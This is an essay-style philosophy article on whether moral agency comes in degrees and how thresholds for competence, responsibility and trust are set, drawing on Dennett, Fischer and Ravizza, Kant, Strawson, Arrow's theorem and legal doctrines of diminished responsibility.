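# Degrees of moral agency, and how thresholds for competence, responsibility and trust are set

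## What does it mean to say that moral agency comes in degrees?

A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them, so that others can hold it to moral requirements. Ordinary adults are the standard example, while newborn babies are not yet moral agents. Gradualists about moral agency hold that the abilities that make someone a moral agent come in degrees, that no natural boundary separates agents from non-agents, and that people draw lines, such as a minimum age for criminal liability, for practical purposes.

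Suppose someone promises to feed a woman's cat while she is away for the weekend, but goes off to enjoy himself instead. If he is four, she will probably not be angry with him, though she may wonder who left him in charge of the cat. His parents might explain to him that when you promise something, the other person counts on it. If he is twelve, she is cross and expects an apology, but she makes some allowance for his age and asks somebody else next time. If he is an adult, she resents what he did and makes no such allowance. If she paid him, she may also want her money back, and could in principle sue for it.

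The cat is equally hungry in all three cases, but the promisers differ in how much they could understand and control. Most people adjust their response to that difference without any theory.

### Agency, accountability and the law

Several things vary at once in this example, and it helps to name them separately. Accountability is being open to blame, praise or sanction for what one did. Competence is having the abilities that a given task, right or role requires, at the level it requires. A boy of twelve may be competent to fill a cat's bowl but not to give a diabetic cat its injections. Trust here means letting an agent act with a given amount of freedom and oversight because of what one knows about it. An owner who hands over her key shows more trust than one who also asks a parent to look in. Someone can be competent and fully accountable without being trusted, like the adult who lost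 the owner's trust by forgetting the cat.

A legal agent can act with legal effect, for instance by signing a binding contract, and can be held legally liable. Legal agency only partly overlaps with moral agency. A boy of twelve knows that he ought to keep his word, yet most legal systems would not enforce a contract against him as they would against an adult. Traina (2009) argues in *Children and Moral Agency* that both children and adults should nearly always count as moral agents, and that this does not by itself make either of them legally liable. A company, by contrast, can sign contracts and lose lawsuits whether or not it can recognise a moral reason.

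Philosophers use "moral agent" in different ways. Haksar (1998), in *Moral agents*, applies the term to those who are accountable for at least some of their conduct, and who therefore have duties and are open to praise and blame. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that something might have some of these features without the others. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, offers a schema that names certain abilities, then the actions they make possible, then the responses those actions warrant. For example, keeping a promise to feed a cat takes memory, some grasp of what a promise is, and enough self-control to leave a game. Someone who has all of these abilities but keeps playing warrants blame, while someone who has never grasped what a promise is warrants an explanation of it instead.

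### Moral status is something else

To have moral status is to count morally in one's own right, even if only slightly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. A newborn baby has moral status without moral agency, so we owe it a great deal but can't make moral demands of it.

Examples of agency without status are harder to find, and there may not be any. Haksar doubts that there are, unless "moral agency" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. Cabezas (2026), in *Are Children Moral Agents?*, holds that every moral agent also has moral status. Semler, however, argues that an entity with no conscious experience could act for moral reasons and be responsible for its actions. If that is right, and if only beings that can feel have moral status, such an entity would have agency without status. The best real example is a company,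 at least for those who count companies as moral agents. A company can make and break promises, but few people think it matters for its own sake, apart from the people in it.

A person's degree of moral agency is separate from their moral worth, though the two are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a seven-year-old. People typically credit her with the same full moral status as any adult, but also think that adults may overrule her for her own good in some respects. Her lesser agency affects what others may demand of her and decide for her, but not how much she matters.

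### Three claims that can stand or fall separately

Gradualism combines three claims, which we can call the scalar claim, the no-boundary claim and the purpose claim. Someone might reasonably accept one and reject another.

The scalar claim, the best supported of the three, is that the abilities underlying moral agency come in degrees. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) surveys research on how children learn to tell moral rules from conventions. Before they turn three, some children treat breaches of moral rules as more serious than breaches of convention. By four they recognise that conventions could have been different. Between six and nine they get better at separating the two in complicated situations, though many still treat harming someone outside their group as more like a breach of convention. Self-control also takes years to develop. Cabezas cites evidence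 that children of about five can generally pass up a small reward now for a larger one later.

These abilities need not develop together. A child may feel others' distress keenly but have very little control over her temper, while her brother controls his temper well but feels little of others' distress. There may be no answer to which of them is more of an agent. Having less agency may also mean being responsible for fewer things rather than slightly less responsible for everything. Simoneau-Gilbert borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Shapiro, in which it is fair to hold a four-year-old responsible for hitting his sister, but not for loudly pointing out a disabled stranger in the street, because he cannot be expected to see how that might hurt.

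The no-boundary claim is that no fact about these abilities marks where agency begins. This is stronger than the scalar claim and does not follow from it. Water warms by degrees but boils at a definite temperature at a given pressure, and a capacity for moral thought could likewise grow smoothly and bring about something new at a certain level. The scalar claim does create a burden of proof, which *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* sets out for the related case of moral status. Anyone who bases a status on a property that comes in degrees has to justify the degree required as well as the choice of property.

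Simoneau-Gilbert argues that defenders of a threshold cannot easily meet that burden. Her main target is Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher who holds that moral agency requires reflective self-control, roughly the ability to stand back from one's motives, judge whether they are good reasons, and act on that judgement. If Korsgaard sets the threshold low enough to include older children, the people above it still differ a good deal in the ability that makes them agents. If she sets it high enough to exclude them, it is very hard to say when in adulthood anyone reaches it. Either way, a five-year-old who shows great concern for her classmates does not count as exercising moral agency, which many people will find hard to believe.

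This is a serious difficulty for Korsgaard, but it doesn't establish that there is no boundary. Simoneau-Gilbert allows that a Kantian could accept the awkward result that self-control grows gradually but amounts to moral agency only past a certain point. Much of her case concerns how hard that point is to find, and someone who believes in a boundary that nobody can locate could agree with nearly all of it.

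A better argument draws on Nailer's distinction between basic moral agency, which requires desires about other people's mental states (such as wanting someone to stop being sad), and flexible moral agency, which requires using moral reasons to guide what one does. On a reading of the developmental evidence that Nailer admits is contested, the basic kind appears at around eighteen months and the flexible kind no earlier than about three and a half years, because each depends on a new way of representing the world in thought. If both steps are real, there are two natural boundaries, and which one counts as the start of moral agency depends on the response one wants to justify, not on the facts about children alone. The earlier step is enough to justify blame if blame is only a negative attitude towards someone who acted from ill will, but the later step is needed to hold a child to account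 if that means expecting her to justify herself and try to improve. The no-boundary claim is therefore most plausible in a modest form, which allows that there may be natural breaks but denies that any of them is uniquely the boundary of agency.

The purpose claim is that people draw lines where those lines serve some end, such as keeping roads safe or sparing children from punishments they could not have understood. Neither this claim nor the no-boundary claim implies the other. Even if there is no natural boundary, people might draw lines out of habit or prejudice, or draw none and judge each person individually. A legislature might also ignore a natural boundary that does exist, because a birth certificate is much easier to check than a state of mind.

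The claim that purposes determine where lines are drawn is surely too generous as history, since tradition or a forgotten compromise set many of them. It works better as a standard, meaning that we should appeal to a line's purpose when we defend the line or propose to move it. By that standard, one person can properly fall on different sides of different lines. For example, the boy who forgot the cat owes its owner an apology, but he is too young for her to sue.

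### Dennett and the passing grade

A well-known precursor of the no-boundary claim is Daniel Dennett's 1976 essay *Conditions of Personhood*. Dennett observed that we apply the concept of a person with great confidence but have never found the necessary and sufficient conditions for it. He suspected that there might be none.

Dennett nevertheless thought that six familiar conditions were all necessary for being a person. A person is rational, and we can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it. Whether it is a person depends partly on whether others take a certain attitude towards it, and it can return that attitude. It can communicate in language, and it is conscious in a special way, which Dennett took to be a kind of self-consciousness. The first three conditions depend on one another, and each later condition depends on the ones before it.

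The lowest level requires only that we can usefully predict a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A chess computer qualifies, and so, barely, does a potted ivy that "seeks" the light around a corner. To take the same attitude towards others, a thing must have beliefs and desires about their beliefs and desires. Language adds another level, because a speaker intends the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do. Accountability comes in only near the top. On this account, people are responsible for an action only if they were aware of what they were doing, so that they can give their reasons and others can argue with them about those reasons. Someone unable to listen to reason on some matter cannot be responsible for it.

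Dennett took the concept of a person to describe an ideal, so he did not conclude that whoever meets all six conditions is a person in the full moral sense. Read strictly, the conditions exclude everybody, since no actual creature is perfectly rational or transparent to itself. If we relax them enough for anyone to meet them, we have to choose a "passing grade", and he thought any such grade would be arbitrary.

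That last step seems too quick. No pilot flies perfectly either, but an examiner can still have excellent reasons, based on what the licence is for, to fail a candidate who cannot land in a crosswind. If by "arbitrary" Dennett meant that no reasons bear on where to set the grade, his view conflicts with the purpose claim, which looks more plausible. If he meant only that reasons will not settle the exact level, the two are compatible.

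Dennett's subject is also broader than agency. In his moral sense, a person is someone with both rights and responsibilities, so the notion combines agency with a good deal of moral status. If his conclusion applied to both, a baby's rights would be as much a matter of degree as its duties. Gradualists about agency need only the part of his conclusion that concerns responsibilities.

### What gradualists need not accept, and who disagrees

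Gradualists can agree that the difference between an infant and an adult is enormous. They deny only that one becomes the other at a particular moment. Cabezas argues that young children are already moral agents, but insists that this neither erases the boundary between childhood and adulthood nor reduces the protection adults owe children.

Gradualists think some thresholds are better than others. Licensing drivers at six would kill people, and waiting until forty would keep many capable drivers off the road, but there may be little reason to prefer seventeen to seventeen and a half. A threshold is arbitrary in this sense when there is no sufficient reason to choose its exact level over a nearby one. An arbitrary threshold can still be far better than most of the alternatives.

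Gradualism casts doubt on the idea that responsibility arrives all at once, but it does not imply that nobody is responsible for anything. Haksar notes that we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and might punish it if that did some good, without thinking that the child deserves to suffer. Telling someone what she ought to do, punishing her because it does some good, and thinking that she deserves to suffer are different practices, and a growing child may become a fit subject for them at different times.

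Opponents of gradualism object to it on different grounds. Some philosophers, including Korsgaard on Simoneau-Gilbert's reading, think accountability is all or nothing, even if the abilities behind it develop slowly. Epistemicists about vague terms think there is a sharp boundary, perhaps on a particular day in childhood, but that we cannot discover where it lies. Sceptics about desert, whose position the philosopher Tamler Sommers sets out, deny or strongly doubt that anyone, whatever their abilities, can deserve praise or blame. They object to accountability itself, and could accept everything gradualists say about abilities and lines, since an age limit on driving protects people whether or not anyone deserves praise or blame.

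## How does responsibility vary with an agent's capacities?

The abilities behind moral agency come in degrees, but responsibility may not. A pass mark turns a range of exam scores into two results, and responsibility could work the same way. Philosophers who think responsibility also comes in degrees have to explain what it varies with. Several build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 account of the minimum conditions for responsibility.

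### The minimum

Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a process, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons. They call such a process a mechanism. It must involve both receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them.

Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to be regular, meaning that the reasons a person recognises must form a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows the person's values and beliefs. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate why with Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he did not also see $1,001 or $2,000 as a reason not to buy one, he would not have grasped why the price matters. Fischer and Ravizza also require some of the recognised reasons to be moral.

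Reactivity, by contrast, can be weak. There need only be one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the person has sufficient reason to act differently and acts on it. Fischer and Ravizza ask for so little because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that anyone who can act on a reason in one case can do so in any case. Brink and Nelkin (2013) point out in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* that this makes the standard lopsided. A responsible person must recognise a sensible range of reasons, including moral ones, but need only be able to act on a single reason of any kind.

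Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold concept. On their view, anyone who meets the conditions is responsible, and only blameworthiness comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson think responsibility comes in degrees too. Both pairs agree that two people who commit the same wrong can deserve different amounts of blame, and the minimum conditions for responsibility do not explain why.

### Marcia and Thomas

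Suppose Marcia promises to collect you from the airport but doesn't come because she has been depressed and is having trouble getting off the couch. On a later trip, Thomas breaks the same promise because one of his favourite films is on television. Most people would blame Thomas more, and Coates and Swenson try to explain why.

Marcia and Thomas both meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. Marcia knew that she had good reason to go. She says that she has been failing all her friends lately, so she recognises the same kind of reason in similar cases. She would have left her apartment if it had caught fire, or if a credible caller had offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour. The same is true of Thomas.

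They differ in how much would have had to change before each acted on a sufficient reason. Coates and Swenson make this precise using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. One world is close to another if the differences between them are few or minor, as when a lawn has one extra blade of grass. Some differences matter more than others, so closeness depends on more than their number. If a climber gets safely to the top of a cliff, a world in which he slips and dies is closer to ours than one in which he slips and a lapse in the law of gravity carries him to the top.

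To measure how reactive someone is, we hold the mechanism fixed and find the nearest possible world in which the person has sufficient reason to act differently and does so. The closer that world is, the more reactive the person is, and the more responsible for what they did. Thomas would have gone to the airport if the film had been duller or if he had felt slightly less lazy. Marcia's depression would have kept her at home in a wide range of situations, and it might have taken a fire to make her leave. We would ordinarily say that going was harder for Marcia, and Coates and Swenson take this to mean that the world in which she goes is further away. They do not mean that stronger causes were pushing her to stay, since the causal pressure on the two of them could have been the same.

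The measure gives the right result for this pair, but only because Thomas is easily persuaded to leave. If he loved his films so much that nothing less than a fire would make him leave, the nearest world in which he leaves would be about as remote as Marcia's. The measure would then imply that he is about as little responsible as she is, which seems wrong, because loving films doesn't excuse him.

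One possible repair compares two distances. Let *a* be the distance to the nearest world in which the person chooses to do the right thing, and *b* the distance to the nearest world in which they choose it and also do it. The degree of control is then *a*/*b*. For the devoted film fan this is 1, since he would have gone if he had chosen to. The ratio falls towards 0 as more has to change for a choice to succeed, so Marcia scores lower if she resolves to get up and then can't. People whose illness stops them from choosing at all would need a similar ratio for choice. But ratios require numerical distances, whereas Coates and Swenson only needed to say which of two worlds is closer.

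### A robber of fourteen and a robber of thirty-seven

Reactivity does not explain every difference in blame. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Either would have held back on learning that there were security cameras, and the world would have had to differ only slightly for the cameras to be more prominent. They are equally reactive in this respect, yet most people would hold Alexandra less responsible.

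Coates and Swenson attribute this to receptivity, which can vary in two ways. Some people are sensitive to a wider range of reasons than others, as a wine expert notices qualities that most drinkers miss. The pattern of reasons that someone recognises can also make more or less sense. For example, Larry has little money to spare and thinks a ticket costing over $1,000 is too expensive, but has no such objection to one costing over $500. He is harder to understand than someone equally poor who objects to both, though he is not obviously irrational. Coates and Swenson think young teenagers appreciate fewer moral reasons than adults do, and apply them less consistently, because both skills take experience.

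Coates and Swenson separate the two measures only for clarity. Teenagers also have trouble controlling their impulses, which is a matter of reactivity, and depression can stop someone from noticing reasons as well as from acting on them. Coates and Swenson do not say how to combine the measures, so their account does not rank two people when one is more receptive and the other more reactive. Their verdict on Alexandra also depends on a generalisation about her age. A particular fourteen-year-old might appreciate moral reasons as well as Davis does, in which case her receptivity would be no reason to blame her less.

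One worry is that the account is too kind to bigots. A racist may fail to see any moral reason to treat people equally, and so count as poorly receptive, but racists are among the people we most want to blame. Coates and Swenson reply that some racists dulled their own sensitivity by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts when they could still see the reasons against doing so. These people are responsible for their insensitivity, so it does little to reduce their blame. Coates and Swenson accept that insensitivity is mitigating when upbringing or culture explains it. They think a racist in the American South before the Civil War was blameworthy, but less so than a racist today. This seems reasonable, but it means that to establish how responsible someone is, one would need to know how they came to have their present abilities as well as what those abilities are.

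### Difficulty and fair opportunity

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, agrees that difficulty affects how much praise or blame people deserve, and adds that the sacrifice an action requires can affect it too. But she denies that any measure of reasons-responsiveness, however fine-grained, can capture difficulty. Two people might respond equally well to reasons, in that both keep all their promises and would keep them in the same range of circumstances, yet one does so easily and the other only with great effort. If such cases are possible, how hard it is for someone to do the right thing is distinct from how much would have to change before they did it.

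Another proposal is that degrees of responsibility depend on the quality of a person's reasons for acting, as well as on difficulty. If Thomas had missed the airport run to sit with a distressed neighbour, he would seem less to blame, even though leaving the neighbour would have been no harder for him than leaving his film. But this may not be a difference in responsibility. A better reason may make breaking the promise less wrong, in which case Thomas could be fully responsible for a smaller wrong.

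Some philosophers deny that difficulty is a measure of desert. They regard it as a rough guide at best, and think it bears on whether to express praise or blame rather than on who deserves it. For instance, it may be worth praising a colleague for a kindness that does not come easily to him, because he needs the encouragement. On this view, we need another reason to blame Marcia less, and an obvious candidate is that she showed less disregard for her friend than Thomas did.

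Brink and Nelkin think it is fair to blame people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, which requires both normative competence and situational control. Normative competence is the ability to recognise wrongdoing and the ability to act accordingly. People who have these abilities but don't use them are still competent, since otherwise everybody who gave in to temptation would have an excuse. Someone lacks situational control if, for example, a criminal threatens to hurt her family unless she drives a getaway car. She is as competent as anybody, but her situation gives her at least a partial excuse.

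On this account, weak reactivity is not enough for responsibility. Brink and Nelkin describe an agoraphobic woman who would leave home only under an imminent threat of death, which hardly shows that she could have left for an ordinary reason. They also ask why, if anyone who can act on one reason can act on any, anyone who can recognise one moral reason could not recognise them all, a conclusion Fischer and Ravizza reject. This strong argument suggests that responsibility requires people to be able to act on reasons with some regularity, though Brink and Nelkin deliberately leave vague how much.

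They also suggest that competence and situation may interact. Teenagers are worse than adults at resisting their peers, so the same group pressure might excuse a teenager but not an adult. A person may also need less ability to be culpable for an unprovoked assault, which is clearly wrong, than for a misjudgement in a confusing situation. If so, the level of ability at which responsibility begins depends on what the person did and the circumstances they faced.

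### Could have done otherwise, or did it for a reason?

The legal philosopher Michael Moore also thinks that responsibility comes in degrees, but he measures it by the strength of people's desires and intentions. On his view, someone who recognises a conflict between her desires and acts on the strongest of them has no excuse. Questions of excuse arise when people fail to choose what they most want, or fail to do what they have chosen. They could have chosen otherwise if a strong enough desire would have led them to do so. They could have acted otherwise if a firm enough intention would have led them to do so, where morality determines how firm an intention we can expect of that type of person. The more extra desire or firmness they would have needed, the less responsible they are. Moore accepts that we have to stipulate, somewhat arbitrarily, where "won't" ends and "can't" begins.

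One objection to Moore's measure draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Alan eats a slice of cake although he most wants to keep to his diet, and nothing about him reduces his responsibility. In a second version, a neuroscientist is watching his brain and would make him choose the cake if she saw a strong desire to refuse it. She never sees one and does nothing. Her presence doesn't affect why Alan eats the cake, so it shouldn't affect how responsible he is. But with her there, no desire to refuse, however strong, would have stopped him from eating it, so on Moore's measure he is no longer responsible.

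Moore can try to exclude the neuroscientist by considering only what Alan's own brain would have done without her interference. But the back-up could be part of Alan. Suppose he has a dormant compulsive disorder that would have taken over if he had badly wanted to refuse the cake. The disorder played no part in what happened, and he ate the cake for his own reasons. He still seems fully responsible, although no desire to refuse, however strong, would have stopped him.

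Coates and Swenson can answer the neuroscientist case because they compare worlds only by the chain of causes that leads to the action, so a neuroscientist who doesn't intervene makes no difference. They can probably handle the dormant disorder too, because they hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated, which was ordinary deliberation. But this works only if there is a principled way to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins.

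A more radical response is to ignore what Alan would have done and look only at what caused him to act. People are then responsible for an action to the extent that reasons brought it about. But two people can act for the same reason and still differ in responsibility. Betty, like Alan, eats cake because she wants some, but she would have eaten it even if someone had poisoned it, because she cannot weigh reasons about food against any others. Carolina Sartorio, a philosopher who works on causation and free will, suggests solving this by counting absences as causes. The absence of poison is then part of why Alan ate the cake, but not part of why Betty did. Alan's degree of responsibility is the share that reasons for eating, together with the absence of reasons against, contributed to his action. But there is no agreed way to measure such shares, and some philosophers deny that an absence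 can cause anything.

These accounts disagree sharply about addiction. Take a man who gives in to a craving for a drug, and who would have resisted only if somebody had held a gun to his head:

- For Fischer and Ravizza, the gun shows that he is weakly reactive. If he also recognises reasons in a regular pattern, he meets their conditions.
- On Coates and Swenson's measure, he is responsible only to a low degree, because a world in which someone holds a gun to his head is remote.
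- Brink and Nelkin would say that he is not responsible, or at least not fully.
- Moore would hold him fully responsible if he saw the conflict between the craving and his other desires and resolved it in favour of the drug.
- On the causal view, it depends on what moved him. If he took the drug to relieve withdrawal, and had no strong enough reason against it, he is fully responsible even if he could not have resisted. If he craved it while expecting neither pleasure nor relief, he is less responsible.

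Brink and Nelkin's verdict seems the most plausible of these when the craving would have defeated any ordinary reason to abstain. But the causal view usefully distinguishes between addicts who are equally unable to stop. It also applies to good behaviour. If a child turns down one marshmallow now to have two later, and that is what she most wants to do, Moore would give her full credit. On the causal view, she deserves only partial credit if she succeeded partly because nothing happened to distract her.

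### Diminished responsibility in law

Criminal courts usually have to choose between guilty and not guilty, but lawyers have long noticed that mental disorder comes in degrees. In seventeenth-century England, the jurist Matthew Hale recognised that people could be partially insane but thought this excused no crime. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie argued that if complete madness removes punishment, a lesser disorder should reduce it in proportion.

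Scottish juries later began convicting such defendants of capital crimes while recommending royal mercy. In Dingwall's case in 1867, the judge went further and invited the jury to convict him of culpable homicide instead of murder because of his state of mind. English law introduced a defence of diminished responsibility in 1957, though only for murder. In *R v. Campbell*, a man killed a hitchhiker, and it emerged on appeal that epileptic seizures had damaged his frontal lobes, substantially impairing his control of his emotions and his grasp of what he was doing. The case shows the need for such a defence, because neither full blame nor a complete excuse seems right for him.

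Brink and Nelkin report that American criminal law recognises hardly any partial excuses. Provocation, which can reduce an intentional killing to voluntary manslaughter, is the exception. Otherwise, courts consider lesser impairments only at sentencing. Brink and Nelkin object that this leaves them largely to the judge's discretion, and that a mandatory sentence may prevent the judge from considering them at all. They also argue that partial and complete incapacity are the same kind of consideration, so both should bear on the verdict. They therefore favour a third verdict of guilty but partially responsible, unless it proves unworkable or gives less just results overall. The English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen had suggested something similar in 1883. A third verdict would still involve arbitrary lines, and two of them instead of one, but a defendant who fell just on the wrong side of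 either would lose less.

### Kant and all-or-nothing accountability

Immanuel Kant is the most important source of the opposing view, that accountability does not come in degrees. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he considers a man who tells a malicious lie. We can trace the lie to the man's temperament, his circumstances and the life he has led. Yet we blame him as though none of this mattered, and Kant concludes that at the moment the man lies, "it is entirely his fault".

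Saunders (2018), in *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility*, explains how this follows from Kant's theory of freedom. Kant thought that natural causes determine everything we can experience, including human behaviour. To make room for morality, he placed freedom outside experience, space and time, as a power to start a chain of events independently of all natural causes. The lie is therefore entirely determined when seen as part of nature and entirely free when seen as the work of a free agent, and on neither view can an act be partly free.

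Elsewhere, though, Kant seems to allow degrees. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* he writes that the merit of a good deed grows with the natural obstacles the person had to overcome, such as the sacrifice involved in rescuing a complete stranger. He also thinks it matters whether someone did wrong while agitated or after cool deliberation. The Kant scholar Claudia Blöser reconciles these passages by arguing that a person either is or isn't accountable, but how much praise or blame they deserve can vary. Children's observable abilities develop gradually, and we regard a child as fully accountable once these reach a certain threshold. Part of Blöser's case is that we do not want anyone to be able to question our status as persons easily.

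Saunders doubts that Kant can accept this. If a free act is independent of every natural cause, it is hard to see how agitation or a bad upbringing could make the agent less to blame for it. Blöser can reply that freedom is a capacity, and that natural obstacles may affect whether someone exercises it. But whenever people did exercise it, they would still be entirely free, and so entirely at fault. Kant also holds that we cannot experience freedom, so we could never tell how great an obstacle someone had overcome, or that a child who had reached the threshold was free. Some people need medication to retain their agency. Their freedom seems to come and go with the medication, which is very odd if freedom lies outside time.

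These objections are convincing against Kant but much weaker against Blöser's distinction. Fischer and Ravizza also combine all-or-nothing responsibility with degrees of blame, without placing anything outside nature, so one can accept the combination and reject Kant's theory of freedom. Saunders replies to Blöser's point about status that we can avoid casting doubt on people's personhood without making accountability all or nothing, as we already do when we make allowances for someone who is ill. This reply shows only that the threshold is optional. To show that it is a mistake, gradualists would have to argue that no difference between people just above and just below it could justify holding only those above it accountable.

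### How parents come to blame their children

P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* approaches responsibility from the perspective of the people who blame. It describes the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, with which we respond to others' good or ill will. When we cannot treat someone as an ordinary participant in a relationship, for instance because of a severe mental illness, we suspend these attitudes. We then take an objective attitude and think about how to manage or treat the person.

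Strawson drew this contrast sharply and then qualified it. He observed that parents cannot take either attitude purely, because young children are becoming proper objects of resentment and gratitude but are not yet fully so. Parents therefore compromise, and the compromise shifts steadily as the child grows. A father who tells off his three-year-old for hitting is partly practising a kind of blame that he will later mean in earnest, and the change need not happen on any particular day. Strawson thought that psychoanalysts also partly suspend their ordinary attitudes, since they aim to help their patients reach the point where this is no longer necessary.

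Some of Strawson's followers conclude that people are responsible because resentment towards them is appropriate. Brink and Nelkin think instead that resentment is appropriate because the person is responsible, and that our responses are only evidence of that responsibility.

Shawn Wang has raised a difficulty for the view that facts about responses such as resentment make people responsible. In Wang's example, Heru and Henry both steal from Ann, and Heru is very slightly less morally competent than Henry. Heru should then be very slightly less responsible. But human emotions are fairly coarse, and Ann's resentment cannot vary by so small a degree. If responsibility varies more finely than resentment does, facts about resentment cannot be what makes people responsible.

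A recent reply is that emotions vary more finely than Wang allows. An emotion involves attention, bodily feeling and urges to act, and each of these can vary slightly. The philosopher Laura Silva points to research in which fear responses vary closely with a threat's size, its speed and the distance to safety. Resentment also expresses a concern about whether others bear us good or ill will. As Daniel Coren has argued, parents adjust that concern in many small steps as their child grows up. Strawson's followers can then say that people are responsible to a given degree because they are appropriate targets of resentment to that degree.

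This is a good account of parents, who have years to adjust. It answers Wang less well, because however finely Ann's feelings vary, we can imagine a smaller difference between Heru and Henry. Strawson's followers might do better to say that Heru merits slightly less resentment than Henry, whether or not Ann could feel the difference, just as two debts can differ by less than the smallest coin. But then they have to explain why, and the natural answer, that Heru is slightly less competent, is very close to Brink and Nelkin's view.

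## Is there a natural boundary between agents and non-agents?

A natural boundary of moral agency would separate agents from non-agents because of what they are like, whether or not the distinction was useful to us. The freezing point of water is a boundary of this kind. An obvious way to look for one in moral agency is to rank everybody by their capacity for agency and then look for a break in the ranking, but both steps are difficult.

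### Can we put agents in order?

Ranking people by moral agency is harder than ranking them by height, which has a single scale, because moral agency depends on several abilities. Semler lists the ability to act, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Someone can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, illustrates the problem in such cases with the word "crowd". Suppose a thousand people are scattered across Hyde Park, while six angry people stand shouting close together outside a government building. Each group is a borderline crowd, since the first is large but sparse and the second is dense but tiny. Now a seventh person joins the six, which makes them more of a crowd than they were. If the six had been exactly as much of a crowd as the thousand, the seven would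 be more of a crowd than the thousand, but they don't seem to be. The two groups were therefore not equal, even though neither was more of a crowd than the other. For some pairs of groups, there is no answer to which is more of a crowd.

Endicott thinks the same is true of competence. Horace may be clearly more competent than some people and clearly less competent than others, while there is no answer to whether he is more competent than Percival. This can happen even if both men are clearly competent, so the problem is not limited to people near the minimum. Some qualities also have no units. One person can be nicer than another, but there is no scale of niceness. Concern for others, which matters a good deal to moral agency, seems more like niceness than like height.

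The girl in the earlier example feels others' distress keenly but has little control over her temper, and her brother is the other way round. If she gets slightly better at controlling her temper, she becomes slightly more of an agent. If the two had been exactly equal before, she would now be more of an agent than her brother, but it would be odd to conclude that she is.

Perhaps the two are roughly equal, and rough equality is good enough, as the philosopher James Griffin holds for options that are hard to compare. Endicott replies with a choice between teaching and law. Someone who sees good reasons for each career, and cannot say that either is better, might still be unable to say so after teachers receive a huge pay rise. If the careers had been roughly equal, such a large rise would have made teaching the better choice. In the same way, the gaps in the order can be so wide that the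 girl might spend a year learning to control her temper and still not be clearly ahead of her brother.

### A cycle of three agents

We might try to fill the gaps with a rule for combining abilities. One attractive rule is that a person is more of an agent than another if she does better on most of the abilities that matter. Suppose we rank three teenagers, Ada, Ben and Cora, on their grasp of moral reasons, their self-control, and how consistently they treat similar cases.

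| Ability | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp of reasons | Ada | Ben | Cora |
| Self-control | Ben | Cora | Ada |
| Consistency | Cora | Ada | Ben |

Ada scores higher than Ben on grasp of reasons and consistency. Ben scores higher than Cora on grasp of reasons and self-control. Cora scores higher than Ada on self-control and consistency. By the rule that whoever scores higher on more of these capacities is more of an agent, Ada is more of an agent than Ben, who is more of an agent than Cora, who is more of an agent than Ada. No boundary can be drawn among the three, because counting some but not all of them as agents would always exclude someone who is more of an agent than a person it includes.

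This is Condorcet's paradox, which is best known from majority voting. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) discusses the same cycle in benchmarks that rank models on several measures at once. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to counting majorities. His theorem concerns rules that turn several rankings of three or more things into a single complete ranking. If we treat each ability as a voter, it implies that no rule can handle every possible combination of rankings while meeting three modest conditions:

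- Anyone who is ahead on every ability comes out ahead overall.
- The order of two people depends only on how those two compare on each ability, and not on how either compares with a third person.
- No single ability settles the whole order by itself.

One way to avoid this problem is to give up the last condition. A Kantian like Korsgaard could say that reflective self-control alone makes someone an agent, so the other abilities don't affect the order. But this helps only if self-control can be measured on a single scale, and it probably can't, since a boy who never hits anyone may be unable to stop himself from lying.

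Another way is to deny that every combination of rankings occurs. *Beyond Arrow* explains that a consistent order can return if the rankings fit together in certain ways. In ordinary childhood the abilities largely develop together, which is why people readily rank a typical fifteen-year-old above a typical three-year-old. This approach works less well for people at a similar stage and for beings with very uneven abilities, such as some AI systems.

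We could also consider how far ahead each teenager is, which Arrow's rules ignore. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes how the economist Amartya Sen showed that more rules for combining people's interests become available once we can compare one person's gains with another's. The equivalent here would be to compare Ada's lead in grasp of reasons with Ben's lead in self-control. Suppose we could, and gave 9 points for each first place in the table, 6 for each second and 3 for each third. All three teenagers would score 18. If we then doubled the weight of grasp of reasons, Ada would lead with 27 points. Doubling self-control instead would put Ben in the lead, and doubling consistency would put Cora there. The order depends on the weights, and it is hard to see what natural fact could determine them.

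### The disordered middle

In *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, Katz and Sandroni (2021) defend the courts' practice of ruling that a killing either was or wasn't self-defence, although many killings fall somewhere in between. One could reasonably object that a defendant whose case is sixty per cent of the way to self-defence should get sixty per cent of the benefit. Katz and Sandroni answer that this assumes we can put the in-between cases in at least a rough order, and that generally we can't.

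Their simplest example is a committee with six jobs to fill and a hundred candidates. The members all agree to reject ninety and hire three, but disagree about the other seven. If the number of jobs is flexible, they will be tempted to hire either three people or ten. To hire any number in between, they would have to rank the seven, and different reasonable methods produce different rankings.

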